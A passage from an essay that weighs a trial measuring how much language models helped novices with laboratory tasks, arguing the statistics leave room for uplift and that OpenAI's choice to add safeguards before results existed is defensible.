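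Rudner's argument applies to the trial's own statistics. The usual significance test limits the chance of wrongly reporting an effect to 5%, but here it left a 64% chance of missing a doubling. That balance is strange if missing a danger is the worse mistake. The researchers' later analysis is more useful for deciding on safeguards. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the intermediate steps.

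The trial doesn't show that OpenAI's precaution was a mistake. The researchers don't name ChatGPT agent among the models, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants did get GPT-5 for the last two weeks, and OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of that model as High for the same precautionary reason. But an average over 77 people is weak evidence about an unusually determined novice, the kind of person who most worried OpenAI's specialists. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

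OpenAI also had to decide on safeguards before the trial's results existed. The trial ended five weeks after ChatGPT agent's release, and the paper is dated February 2026. If the company had released the model on schedule but waited for the paper before adding safeguards, people could have used the model without them for seven months.
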